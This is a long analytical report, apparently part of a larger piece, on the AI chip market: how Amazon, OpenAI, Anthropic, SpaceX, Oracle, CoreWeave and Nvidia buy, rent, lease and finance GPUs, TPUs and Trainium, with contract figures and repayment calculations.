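Amazon's GPU purchases have grown alongside its custom-chip program. They roughly doubled as Trainium2 arrived, and the deals for 2026 to 2028 point to another large increase. Trainium may still have replaced many GPUs that Amazon would otherwise have bought, but overall demand grew fast enough for GPU purchases to rise anyway.

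Amazon keeps buying Nvidia's chips partly because its customers' software is written for them. Jassy wrote that AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA", and Epoch AI argues that a cloud company that cut back sharply on Nvidia's chips would risk losing market share. The 100,000 GPUs for the US government are an example of demand that Trainium can't easily meet. TorchNeuron should make it easier to move software to Trainium, but it's only weeks old, and customers will need time to trust it. Amazon's GPU commitments through 2028 suggest that it doesn't expect most customers to switch soon.

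Software matters less for Bedrock and for the biggest model developers. Anthropic already runs its models on several types of chip. OpenAI rented Nvidia capacity from AWS even though it has the engineers to adapt its code. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* suggests that the main attraction was speed, because AWS had some of the capacity ready immediately.

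That points to the shortage of computing capacity, for which the evidence is stronger. Amazon had presold most of its Trainium3 supply by the spring, and Jassy said in the summer that even $220 billion of capital expenditure wouldn't meet 2026 demand. Nvidia also depends on TSMC and the same memory makers, but it has reserved much of their output, which Amazon can get only by buying GPUs.

A shortage of Trainium chips explains Amazon's Nvidia purchases only if Amazon has electricity and buildings to spare. Otherwise, every GPU would take power or space that a cheaper Trainium chip could have used. Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, so it may well have room for more chips than Annapurna can supply. The shortage explains purchases in 2026 better than those planned for 2028, because Amazon intends to be selling Trainium to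 others by then, which would be odd if it still couldn't get enough for itself. Customers' preferences and Vera Rubin's better performance are more likely reasons for the later purchases.

There is hardly any public evidence on whether Trainium gives Amazon bargaining power with Nvidia. A buyer with a good chip of its own can credibly threaten to order fewer GPUs, and Nvidia might respond with a lower price or earlier delivery. But the terms of the August agreement are secret, and Epoch AI's assumed discount of 5% to 10% applies to hyperscalers in general, including those with much weaker chips. If Amazon did get a better price because of Trainium, GPUs would become more attractive to buy.

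## OpenAI and Anthropic: model developers that use chips owned by others

Much of the demand for TPUs and Trainium comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few chips. Together they used nearly 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 15% of the world's total, and they have since signed up for far more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $1.4 trillion of the compute contracts it tracks to the two companies, counting some contracts at their maximum value. Their choice of chips therefore matters a great deal to Nvidia, even though neither is one of its main direct customers.

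### How much compute they use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
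| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Cloud customers, advertising systems and other uses accounted for the rest.

Developers rarely publish which chips they use, so Epoch AI works from other evidence, such as electrical power, spending on compute and its own research on large data centers. It uses the same kind of simulation as for its ownership figures and acknowledges that this involves some guesswork (Epoch AI, 2026). The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are especially wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips. The median estimate for DeepMind is about a third of what Google owned. OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence, but Anthropic was almost certainly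 well behind OpenAI.

The estimate for OpenAI rests on firmer ground because the company has published its power capacity for three years:

| End of year | Power capacity | Epoch AI's estimate, H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 | about 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 | about 0.6 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million | about 0.9 million |

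OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years while its power capacity grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and training.

The order may have changed since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At its third-quarter pace, it would spend nearly $40 billion in a year. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, though, so Anthropic's capacity probably grew more slowly than its spending.

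### OpenAI's suppliers

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. Cape Fear Advisors, relying on reporting by the writer Ed Zitron, says in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year still went to Microsoft. That amount probably includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as payments for compute.

OpenAI has since spread its contracts across several suppliers. AIStockWire puts their total at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. It lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, which matches the $38 billion that OpenAI and Amazon announced in November 2025 plus the $100 billion they added in February 2026. CoreWeave's three contracts from 2025 come to $22.4 billion.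 The remaining $20 billion is presumably for Cerebras, which makes very large inference chips.

The total excludes AMD's chips and OpenAI's own chip, because OpenAI announced those agreements in gigawatts rather than dollars. The table combines the dollar figures with the terms that OpenAI and its partners have announced.

| Supplier | Chips | Size | Start | Buys or rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Mainly Nvidia GPUs so far | about $300 billion | Mostly from 2027 | Rents |
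| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | $250 billion | Agreed October 2025 | Rents |
| Amazon | Nvidia GPUs, then about 2 gigawatts of Trainium | $138 billion | November 2025 | Rents |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs | $22.4 billion | 2025 | Rents |
| Cerebras | Cerebras's own | 750 megawatts, probably about $20 billion | 2026 | Rents |
| AMD | MI450 and later GPUs | 6 gigawatts | Planned for late 2026 | Buys, possibly through cloud partners |
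| Broadcom | OpenAI's own design | 10 gigawatts | Planned for late 2026 | Buys, possibly through cloud partners |
| Google | TPUs | Not public | Not public | Reportedly plans to buy |

The rows may overlap. OpenAI could put some of the AMD GPUs in a data center that it rents from Oracle, and the same computing capacity would then appear both as an AMD chip order and as part of the Oracle contract. Adding the gigawatts to the dollars therefore makes little sense.

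AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply the GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. It also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend on how many GPUs OpenAI deploys and on AMD's share price. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion. Daloopa valued Meta's order for the same amount of AMD capacity at $60 billion. If OpenAI earns all the shares, they could therefore be worth more than it pays for the chips. AMD is in effect offering a large discount, paid in shares, to get a leading developer to make its software work on AMD's hardware.

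Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer. The chip has enough fast memory next to its circuits to produce tokens much more quickly than a GPU, which is useful when a person is waiting for an answer. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028, and the next month it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that runs on Cerebras hardware. The Cerebras chips were a specialized addition to OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI said at the time that GPUs remained the foundation for both training and inference.

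### OpenAI's own chip and the plan to buy TPUs

OpenAI announced its custom accelerator with Broadcom in October 2025, after about 18 months of joint work. OpenAI designs the chip and the system around it. Broadcom helps develop them and supplies the Ethernet networking, much as it does for Google's TPUs. The companies planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The full deployment would include more than 5 million accelerators if each chip needs about as much power as Microsoft's Maia 300.

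OpenAI is designing a chip because it knows how its own models behave and can build hardware around them. It can also avoid paying Nvidia's margin, although Broadcom will charge its own. Unlike Microsoft, it doesn't have to persuade another company to adapt its models to the chip. But if it orders too many chips, it has no cloud business to rent them out, and a first-generation design may well be late or slow. Microsoft and Meta both had trouble with early chips.

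In late October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported the TPU plan, citing one person familiar with it, but did not give the price or the number of chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) describes the plan as part of an effort to add capacity quickly. OpenAI later partly confirmed that TPUs would go into data centers dedicated to its models, according to *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), a news report by the French technology site LeMagIT. It did so after Oracle, its largest supplier, said it would offer TPUs. The simplest explanation is that some of OpenAI's TPUs will be in Oracle's data centers. In that case, Oracle may be the legal buyer, and OpenAI will rent the TPUs as it rents GPUs.

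OpenAI's plan to buy a rival's chip a year after announcing its own with Broadcom suggests that it doesn't expect the Broadcom chip to meet its needs soon. But OpenAI may want both chips if it can use all the supply it gets.

Most of this capacity is still planned. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented and mainly using Nvidia GPUs. Amazon began supplying GPUs immediately under the November 2025 contract, and Cerebras has been serving one of OpenAI's models since February 2026. AMD and Broadcom are together supposed to supply 16 gigawatts, more than eight times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but almost all of it would arrive after 2026 even if both kept to their schedules. The TPU purchase has no published contract.

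### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's contracts are much easier to examine because it had to describe them to investors before listing its shares. Its prospectus, the *S-1* filed on October 26, 2026, left some totals blank, and amendments in November filled them in. The minimums below for the three big clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Several of the other terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

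| Supplier | Chips | Size | Start | Buys or rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | April 2026 | Rents |
| Amazon | Mainly Trainium | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | May 2026 | Rents |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | November 2026 | Rents |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | May 2026 | Rents |
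| "Anthropic Direct" partners | Probably mostly TPUs | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Mostly from 2027 | Leases equipment |
| Google and other providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | 2028–2031 | Depends on how they deploy it |

Anthropic also has smaller suppliers, including the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. It has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contract in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus, so even that unusually detailed prospectus leaves out at least one large deal.

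Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The SpaceX contracts, however, can be ended by either side on 90 days' notice after an initial period that runs into early 2027.

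Minimum payments can also understate what Anthropic will spend. The Amazon agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to inter.capital, an investor blog, but the minimum works out to only $11 billion a year. Microsoft pays IREN almost $10 billion a year per gigawatt for GPU capacity. At that price, $11 billion a year would pay for little more than one gigawatt. Trainium is cheaper, but probably not a fifth of the price, so Anthropic will likely pay Amazon well over the minimum if it uses all 5 gigawatts.

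Parekh reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve TPUs. The October filing gives a Google cloud minimum of $114.5 billion, since raised to $121.3 billion. Adding the $125.2 billion of equipment rent and the later TPU capacity gives $365 billion to $390 billion, or $372 billion to $397 billion with the higher minimum. The $400 billion figure is about right if the leased equipment is nearly all TPUs, which seems likely. At $26 billion to $34 billion per gigawatt, the range implied by other TPU sales, the rent would cover 3.7 to 4.8 gigawatts. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports, citing Broadcom's filing, that Broadcom has separately agreed to provide about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

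A large part of the $400 billion is uncertain. Anthropic leaves the $125 billion to $150 billion for 2028–2031 out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on prices and on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Tom's Hardware reports that how much of Broadcom's capacity Anthropic uses depends on its continued commercial success.

### Leasing instead of renting from a cloud

The equipment leases are part of a program called Anthropic Direct, which gives Anthropic more control than an ordinary cloud contract. Partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects to save money in the long term and wants to depend less on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first in a shortage.

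Epoch AI has traced the financing for one group of sites, where Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and five data centers from the cloud company Fluidstack. Lenders provided about $35 billion to buy the TPU systems, and Broadcom supports much of that debt under certain conditions if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders arranged much of this financing early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were relying heavily on future growth and on Broadcom.

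Broadcom will also let Anthropic postpone its rent. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of quarterly lease fees with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter instead of collecting cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion:

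$$1 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.09}{4}\right)^{12} \approx 1.31$$

New notes issued during a breach of the agreement carry 13% interest. This credit is expensive for a company with a lot of cash, so Anthropic may never use most of it.

Anthropic may not strictly own the TPUs it leases, as Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 puts it, but the leases take those chips out of Google's fleet. They also leave Anthropic with more of the risk that the chips lose value, because it must pay rent for five years whatever happens to the market.

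### Running one model on several types of chip

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and its prospectus also mentions AMD's GPUs. A trained model is a file of numbers that any of these chips can read, but the software that does the arithmetic is harder to move from one kind of chip to another.

The most demanding operations need small, carefully written programs called kernels, which control when the chip moves each block of numbers from memory and which circuits multiply it. A kernel for an Nvidia GPU won't work on a TPU, whose circuits form a large grid, and a direct translation may run but leave much of the chip idle. Engineers therefore write or tune kernels separately for each type of chip. Compilers can automate some of this work, especially for ordinary operations, but a developer that spends billions on inference has good reason to optimize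 the rest by hand.

Engineers then have to divide the model among chips. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The weights alone fill 1,000 gigabytes, so they need at least six B200s, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each, or seven Trainium3s, which have 144. The best division also depends on the network that connects the chips. Engineers can split a single layer across many chips if every chip in the group can reach every other quickly, but they need a different layout if each chip communicates fastest with its neighbors.

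Even with correct software, two types of chip can give slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This usually makes no difference, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs, and therefore the rest of the answer. A developer therefore has to compare the quality of many answers on each chip, rather than check that the outputs are identical.

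In September 2025 Anthropic explained a series of bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One was a configuration error on its TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another came from the TPU compiler and didn't affect the other chips Anthropic used. Parts of the TPU software calculated at different levels of precision and got different results for which token was most probable, so the system sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

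Training is harder to spread across chip types than serving. The chips exchange results throughout training, so a mixed group would run only as fast as its slowest chips, and small numerical differences between chip types could build up. A developer will usually train a given model on one type of chip and serve it on several, or run different experiments on different types.

Anthropic also has software that decides which work goes to which chip. Long prompts might go to one type and requests that need fast answers to another. The company says this took "years of significant investment to build", as Forlini quotes from the prospectus. The advantage grows in a shortage, because Anthropic can use capacity from almost any seller, while a developer tied to one type of chip has fewer to choose from. When demand for its coding and office tools surprised the company in 2026, it rushed to sign contracts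 with SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

OpenAI has more porting to do, since most of its software was developed on Nvidia's GPUs. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI created for writing kernels, helps because it works on both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Supporting TPUs, Trainium and its own chip will take more new work. But the fixed cost of that work is small next to compute spending of $50 billion a year. If a port cost $500 million a year, it would pay for itself by cutting that spending by 1%.

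### How a developer's choice becomes someone else's order

When a developer signs a large contract, its cloud provider has to get the chips. Equipment accounted for about 60% of the value of Microsoft's contract with IREN. If the same proportion applied to Anthropic's $44.9 billion contract with Microsoft, that contract would lead to about $27 billion of orders for GPU servers. This is around two thirds of what Microsoft spent with Nvidia in the year to January 2026, although the contract lasts more than six years and Microsoft may use some GPUs it already has. Anthropic wouldn't appear in Nvidia's accounts as the buyer.

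Amazon will meet most of its contract with Anthropic with its own Trainium chips, so the orders go to TSMC, memory makers and Wiwynn rather than to Nvidia. If Anthropic could use only GPUs, Amazon would have to buy more of them from Nvidia or lose the customer. Oracle has no chip of its own, and its other customers mostly want Nvidia's, but if it fills part of an OpenAI data center with TPUs, it also needs fewer GPUs there.

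Minimum payments make it safer for a cloud company to replace GPUs with its own chips. Thousands of possible customers could rent a spare GPU, but few could use a spare Trainium chip without changing their software. A customer that must pay for ten years removes much of the risk that the custom chips will earn nothing. This may be why Google and Amazon have expanded their custom chips so fast, and why OpenAI and Anthropic matter more to the chip market than their share of use suggests. Enterprises with smaller needs can't offer such guarantees.

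But the developers' choices aren't entirely independent, because an investment from a chip's seller makes that chip more attractive than its price and speed alone would. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity targets under their commercial agreements. Google offers up to $20 billion, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Nvidia also invests in its customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the financing encourages the use of Nvidia's chips as well as custom ones. Anthropic would probably use many Trainium chips and TPUs even without the investments, because they have other advantages, notably cost.

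### Whether the developers can pay

In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for compute and supporting infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Other published totals are lower, partly because some reporters used the incomplete October filing. AIStockWire's ledger, which covers only contracts for computing power, lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic.

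Anthropic's customers have promised far less. In June, their contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut their use or leave with little notice. If a competitor released a better model or forced prices down, Anthropic's income could fall within weeks while most of its compute bills stayed the same.

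Anthropic can pay for its compute for now. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, and compute cost 58% of that revenue. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but this included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About half of the compute bill, $5.0 billion, came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. This gives developers a reason to sign long contracts before they are sure of demand, since those that wait have to pay more or go without compute.

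Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), about 97% of the shares in the main offering came from the company itself. Together, the cash and investments and the sale proceeds would cover the next year's $70.7 billion roughly three times, even with no revenue.

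The following years look harder. Anthropic would still have $381 billion to pay between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, it would need around $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate. It could reach that by the middle of the period if revenue grew by about 50% a year, which is much slower than its recent growth but very fast for a company of that size. The calculation leaves out the extra TPU capacity for 2028–2031 and any contracts Anthropic has yet to sign.

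Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered such doubts at a conference in December 2025. He said the company has to reserve capacity years before it knows its revenue, and that if it buys too little, it will lose customers to competitors. To avoid buying too much, it plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it should be able to pay in about nine cases out of ten. Revenue has since grown enormously, but Anthropic signed most of its current contracts after he spoke and hasn't published the forecast behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether it was as cautious in signing them.

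Anthropic has some room to adjust if demand changes. It can drop the SpaceX contracts, under which it would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Less than a third of its compute in the first half of the year served customers, and most of the rest went to research and training. If demand rose, it could therefore earn more from its existing capacity by moving chips from research to customers. If demand fell, cutting research would save little, because Anthropic would still owe the contractual minimums. Further financing from Google would also be least reliable then, because Google can defer part of it when Anthropic misses revenue targets.

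OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has published no prospectus. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, and it plans to spend almost four times as much on compute in 2026. Most of its contracts have no public cancellation terms, so it may be able to postpone or renegotiate a large part of its $730.4 billion in contracts. When similar concerns were raised in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He also said that OpenAI might sell computing capacity directly to other companies. LeMagIT sees the TPU purchase partly as a way to get more computing time to sell, but considers the strategy financially risky. Reselling would help if only OpenAI had too much capacity, but it would help less if demand for AI fell everywhere, because other companies would be trying to sell their capacity too.

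## SpaceX, Oracle and CoreWeave: companies that buy GPUs to rent them out

Oracle, CoreWeave and now SpaceX buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent many of them out, mostly to model developers and hyperscalers. Oracle and CoreWeave don't have enough cash to pay for all the chips in advance, so they sign customers to contracts lasting several years, then borrow against those contracts or ask the customers for part of the money early. Nvidia supports some of these companies with investments, guarantees and rental contracts of its own.

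### SpaceX rents to its competitors

xAI built its Colossus data centers to train and run its own Grok models. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and was soon renting capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. By October, Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Google is probably a customer too, under the $5.8 billion lease that Alphabet disclosed in its June filing.

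The May deal covered about 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. If so, Anthropic was paying about $7.80 per GPU-hour, more than three times the $2.31 that a GB300 costs its owner in the AgentX comparison. The actual price was probably lower, because the deal included capacity at both Colossus sites and the GPU count may cover only the first.

*Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors it was renting out "unused compute capacity" and could take it back for its own projects. SpaceX had good reason to seek customers, since its AI business had an operating loss of more than $6 billion in 2025, about four times the previous year's. The May deal alone would bring in $15 billion a year.

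Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month, based on a draft filing that put the cost of the first Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, or $810 million for 300 megawatts. That can't include the GPUs, since 220,000 of them at $30,000 each would cost another $6.6 billion. SpaceX would still recover the combined cost quickly, with about six months of rent, before electricity and other running costs.

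SpaceX also keeps buying. Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth* cites estimates by Gene Munster, the investor who identified SpaceX as the company Nvidia reclassified. He estimates that SpaceX made up about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter, or nearly $5 billion, up from 3% in the previous quarter. The 3% estimate looks low, because it works out to about $2.4 billion, while the revision to Nvidia's tables implies $5.2 billion.

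Munster also cites a SpaceX plan to bring 8 gigawatts of computing capacity online in 2027. At $5 billion a quarter and just under $50,000 per GPU, SpaceX could buy about 400,000 GPUs a year, which would use only about 0.8 gigawatts. To meet the plan with Nvidia's hardware, it would have to buy GPUs roughly ten times as fast. SpaceX's orbital data centers won't add much capacity at first, because the satellite it plans to launch in late 2027 has a 120-kilowatt computing payload, less than one GB300 rack uses.

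### How a contract pays for GPUs

CoreWeave typically puts the GPUs for a large contract in a subsidiary, which borrows the money to buy them. The lenders have a claim on both the hardware and the customer's payments, so they care more about the customer's credit than CoreWeave's. The parent company also borrows from unsecured lenders, who have no claim on particular GPUs and charge higher interest. When Nebius announced a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025, it described a similar plan to pay for the equipment with cash from the deal and debt secured on the contract.

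IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft shows how the numbers fit together. In February 2026, IREN said it had arranged a $3.6 billion loan for the GPUs at an interest rate below 6%. With Microsoft's prepayment, this covers about 95% of the equipment order. If IREN pays 6% and repays the loan in equal annual installments over the five years, each payment is

$$\frac{3.6 \times 0.06}{1 - 1.06^{-5}} \approx 0.85 \text{ billion dollars}$$

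Microsoft still owes about $7.8 billion after the prepayment, or an average of $1.55 billion a year, so the rent covers each loan payment almost twice. Over the whole contract, the result is:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's payments | $9.7 billion |
| GPUs and related equipment | $5.8 billion |
| Interest | about $0.7 billion |
| Left for buildings, electricity, staff and profit | about $3.2 billion |

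If IREN borrowed at 14.5%, roughly the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in November 2026, it would pay $1.7 billion in interest and have only $2.2 billion left. The customer's commitment therefore saves IREN about $1 billion in interest alone.

IREN's reported profit also depends on how long it expects the GPUs to last. In 2025, CoreWeave spread the cost of its servers over six years and Nebius over four. On $5.8 billion of equipment, the annual charge would be $0.97 billion over six years or $1.45 billion over four. Subtracting the charge from $1.94 billion of annual revenue leaves twice as much under the six-year assumption, although the cash is the same. But a company that assumes six years has nearly $1 billion of equipment on its books when the contract ends, and has to write this off if nobody wants the GPUs. The lenders are safer because they have been repaid by then.

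CoreWeave does this on a much larger scale. At the end of September 2026, it had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue and $46.9 billion of debt, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its contracted future revenue had been just over $55 billion a year earlier (CoreWeave, 2025). The company expects capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. In the third quarter, it lost $709 million, and its interest expense was $846 million, four times its operating income.

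Rapid growth makes these results look worse, because CoreWeave has to borrow before a new data center earns anything. The losses should shrink as the data centers open, if they open on time and customers pay.

### Oracle borrows in its own name

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Oracle spent about $14 billion with Nvidia in the year to January 2026. Its roughly $300 billion contract with OpenAI will require far more. If equipment accounts for 60% of the contract's value, as it does for IREN, Oracle or its partners will have to buy about $180 billion worth of equipment.

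Oracle can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave because it also has a profitable software business. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half through debt and the rest through shares and share-linked securities. It said the money was needed to build capacity for customers that had already signed contracts. Oracle also leases data centers from developers, which arrange their own loans for the buildings.

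Oracle told investors in December 2025 that customers could supply their own chips, which would spare Oracle the upfront cost. If OpenAI bought AMD GPUs and put them in an Oracle data center, Oracle would operate the chips, but OpenAI would be their buyer.

### One or two customers

Oracle had $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, and OpenAI's contract made up more than half of it. If the contract runs for five years, it averages about $60 billion a year, over four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Oracle's software business should survive if OpenAI can't pay, but Oracle would have to find other tenants for several gigawatts of capacity.

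CoreWeave depends less on a single customer than it did. In the third quarter of 2025, one customer provided 67% of its revenue. A year later, the two largest provided 30% and 24%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which draws on the company's filings. The filings identify customers only by letters, which can refer to different companies in different periods, so the letters can't be used to track one customer's spending. But the largest customer in 2025 paid about $0.9 billion that quarter, and no customer paid more than about $1.1 billion a year later. That customer's spending therefore grew by at most about $0.2 billion, and at least $2.1 billion of the $2.3 billion growth in quarterly revenue must have come from others.

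The customer with 67% was almost certainly Microsoft, which CoreWeave's prospectus named as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. CoreWeave's 2025 contracts with newer customers included $22.4 billion from OpenAI and, according to the financial news site Parameter, up to $14.2 billion from Meta over six years. Together, the two customers could account for about two thirds of CoreWeave's backlog in September 2025. Nebius got 33% of its revenue from one unnamed customer in the third quarter of 2026, and its biggest announced contracts are with Microsoft and Meta.

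Of the three companies, SpaceX has the fewest known rental customers. Its contracts with Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice after the initial period, so a bank would lend much less against that $120 billion of possible rent than against the same amount under a binding contract.

### Nvidia as investor, guarantor and tenant

Nvidia supports its customers in several ways, and the amounts have grown quickly:

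| Nvidia's role | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Investor in private companies and infrastructure funds | $17.5 billion invested | Year to January 2026 |
| Guarantor of AI clouds' data center leases | Up to $3.5 billion | July 2026 |
| Guarantor for OpenAI's campus in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | August 2026 |
| Renter of cloud capacity | $29 billion committed | July 2026 |

The investment figure comes from Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report. Most of the money went to early-stage startups, including model developers that buy Nvidia's products directly or through cloud companies. Nvidia also owns about 11% of CoreWeave.

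The guarantees cover land, power and the building's shell. If a tenant defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, as Alphabet can under its own guarantees. The guarantees help young cloud companies get sites from landlords that wouldn't otherwise trust them with a long lease.

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is for 4.25 gigawatts of data centers that SB Energy, a power and data center developer, will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that the guarantee covers the value of the data centers rather than OpenAI's rent. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the guarantee takes effect in phases, starting in fiscal 2029. Kress also said that the campus would host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions.

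That condition may be worth as much to Nvidia as the guarantee is to OpenAI. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, 4.25 gigawatts would power around 2.1 million GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 billion at current prices. OpenAI couldn't fill the campus with TPUs or the chip it is developing with Broadcom. Over 20 years, it would have to replace the GPUs several times, presumably with newer ones from Nvidia.

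Nvidia's cloud commitments had more than doubled in a year to $29 billion. Hudson Labs, a financial research firm, says some newer arrangements share revenue with AI clouds. Nvidia uses rented capacity partly for its own research. Under a September 2025 agreement initially valued at $6.3 billion, it must also buy any capacity CoreWeave has not sold to others, an obligation that runs through April 2032. CoreWeave can therefore order GPUs with less risk of leaving them idle.

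The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. The $170 billion probably includes the Ohio guarantee. If so, more than half of it supports a single model developer, OpenAI.

### Does Nvidia's money inflate demand?

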